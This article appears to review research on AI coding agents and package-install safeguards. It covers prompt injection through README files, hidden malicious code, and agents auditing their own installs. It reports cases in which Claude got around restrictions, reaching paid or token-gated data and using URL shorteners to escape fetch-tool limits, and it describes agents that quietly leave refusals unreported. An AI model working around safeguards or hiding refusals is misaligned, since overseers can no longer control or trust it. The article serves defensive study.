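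Other text that the agent reads can work against the team's instructions. Bagmar and Saraf point out that an attacker may control the project's README, and that their results show how easily text can steer an agent. They cite a study by Qu and colleagues in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against strong defenses, but the same malicious code got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when it was hidden in documentation. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test whether a README could make an agent ignore their security instructions.

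### Asking for a review after the install

Developers can also ask an agent to check its own work. OpenSSF suggests that after a coding request, developers ask the agent to find problems in its answer, then make another request to fix them. By the time of this review, code from a package the agent installed may already have run.

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 would catch a malicious package when asked to review their own installs. The agents first set up a project that used an untrusted registry on the local machine. The user then casually asked for a quick security review of what the agent had just installed. Sonnet had installed the malicious package in all 10 runs, and it caught the package in every review. It reported both the untrusted registry and the code that sent out data, and recommended removing the package. Opus had refused to install the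 package in all 10 runs, so it had no malicious install to review.

So Sonnet could recognize the problem but didn't look for it during setup. Real malware would probably be harder to spot in a review, because the test package openly searched for the names of environment variables that might hold secrets, whereas the malicious code in indexed-btree deleted its own traces after running. The wording of the question also suggested that something might be wrong. The researchers didn't ask the same question about harmless packages, which would have shown how often an agent raises a false alarm.

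A single conversation in the same paper shows a similar gap. At a user's request, Claude Opus 4.8 installed `tdqm`, whose name is a misspelling of the popular progress-bar library tqdm, without checking it. When the user pointed this out, the model listed the checks it should have run. It also said the package was harmless and redirected people to tqdm. The user's question practically contained the answer, so the model's admission is weak evidence of what it would do next time.

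Bagmar and Saraf recommend that harnesses run a review after every install by default. This review can limit the damage but can't replace a check before the install.

### When a refusal looks like an attack

In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with YUL, the check stopped an agent from saving an outdated version and sent it a message with the latest one. Most agents corrected the version and continued, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes treated the message as a possible prompt injection, an attacker's instruction hidden in text that a model reads.

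DeepSeek voiced this suspicion in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in two runs with Java packages. The versions YUL suggested had come out after DeepSeek's training data ended, so it couldn't recognize them. It doubted one release of H2, a Java database, because the number "doesn't sound real". In some runs it accepted the suggestion after investigating, for example by comparing the commit identifiers with the official tags on GitHub. In another run, it insisted that version 7 of an action didn't exist. Its distrust prevented the correction in two runs.

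Claude Opus 5.5 received similar messages and expressed no suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the harness. Claude Code tells the model that a hook blocked the action, and its system prompt instructs the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode, the harness that ran DeepSeek, returned YUL's message as an error from the file-writing tool and didn't mention YUL. DeepSeek therefore received an instruction from an unknown source to use a version it didn't recognize.

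This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Opus ran only in Claude Code and DeepSeek only in OpenCode, so the difference could also come from the models. Running each model in both harnesses would have separated the effect of the model from that of the harness.

DeepSeek had some reason to be cautious. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions in a tool's output have no authority by default, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat them as information. Otherwise, instructions on any web page could have authority over an agent. But the Model Spec lets a user or developer give authority to a particular source, and Claude Code's system prompt does this for hooks.

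A team whose harness lacks such a rule can add one to its own instructions. The rule could name the check, explain which actions the check may block and tell the agent where to verify a message. The official registry is a good place to verify one, since DeepSeek accepted some of YUL's suggestions after looking them up.

If a hook copies a package's description into its message, an agent that trusts hook messages may treat the publisher's text as an instruction from the user. The message should therefore contain only the package's name and version, the rule that blocked the install and the approved alternative.

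A cooldown might cause less suspicion than YUL did, because it usually directs the agent to an older version, which is more likely to be in the model's training data. But it is a harder test in another way, because it may leave the agent with nothing to do but wait, whereas YUL always offers an immediate next step when a package exists. Success with YUL therefore doesn't show that agents will comply with a refusal that keeps them from finishing the task.

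Agents can also have good reasons to disagree with a check. In the runs without YUL, both agents chose an older version of a Go package because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. DeepSeek had a weaker reason in another run, where it found that the latest MySQL connector for Java was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Agents should explain such choices so that a person can judge them.

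One DeepSeek run with YUL stopped to ask a clarifying question, and the researchers excluded it because the agent hadn't declared a dependency, which was reasonable in a study of version numbers. In a study of refused installs, however, stopping to ask could be the best possible result.

### What trained models do when something blocks them

Training doesn't yet seem to make Anthropic's models reliably stop at a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and servers. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

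The fetch-tool cases are the most similar to a refused install, because in both the harness imposes a limit that makes the agent's task harder. But the fetch-tool cases involved web access, not packages.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs with such behavior. Claude worked around a restriction in most of the cases Anthropic reported, but this doesn't mean it works around most restrictions it meets.

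Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. According to Rijo, the company says these tools blocked every case it described. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training not yet enough for skills such as search and computer use. Both are good reasons to keep package checks outside the model.

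An agent that respects a refusal can still cause trouble if it doesn't report it. For example, if a proxy blocks an encryption library, the agent might write its own encryption code instead. This complies with the allowlist, but unless the agent mentions the refusal, a reviewer may not realize that the project now depends on untested encryption. The instruction to report refusals is therefore worth including, and a team can check whether the agent followed it by reading the proxy or hook log.

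Anthropic's cases make it plausible that an agent would work around a refused install, but none of them tested cooldowns, provenance checks or allowlists, and they can't show how often this would happen. Bagmar and Saraf measured what agents noticed before an install, but not how agents reacted after the researchers' hook blocked one. They recommend training models to flag suspicious packages, alongside fixed checks that don't depend on the model, but they didn't train any models themselves. Sharma and colleagues observed agents after a block, but only with a check that requires the latest version. Neither paper reports an agent turning off a package check to get an install through.

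A team can test how its own agents respond to a refused install. In an isolated container without credentials, it can ask an agent to update a project to exactly the newest version of caniuse-lite, the package suggested earlier for testing a cooldown, and let the cooldown refuse it. The team can then compare the package manager's settings with a copy from before the test and check whether the agent's report mentions the refusal. One good result isn't enough because the same agent can behave differently from run to run, and a new model or harness version calls for another test.
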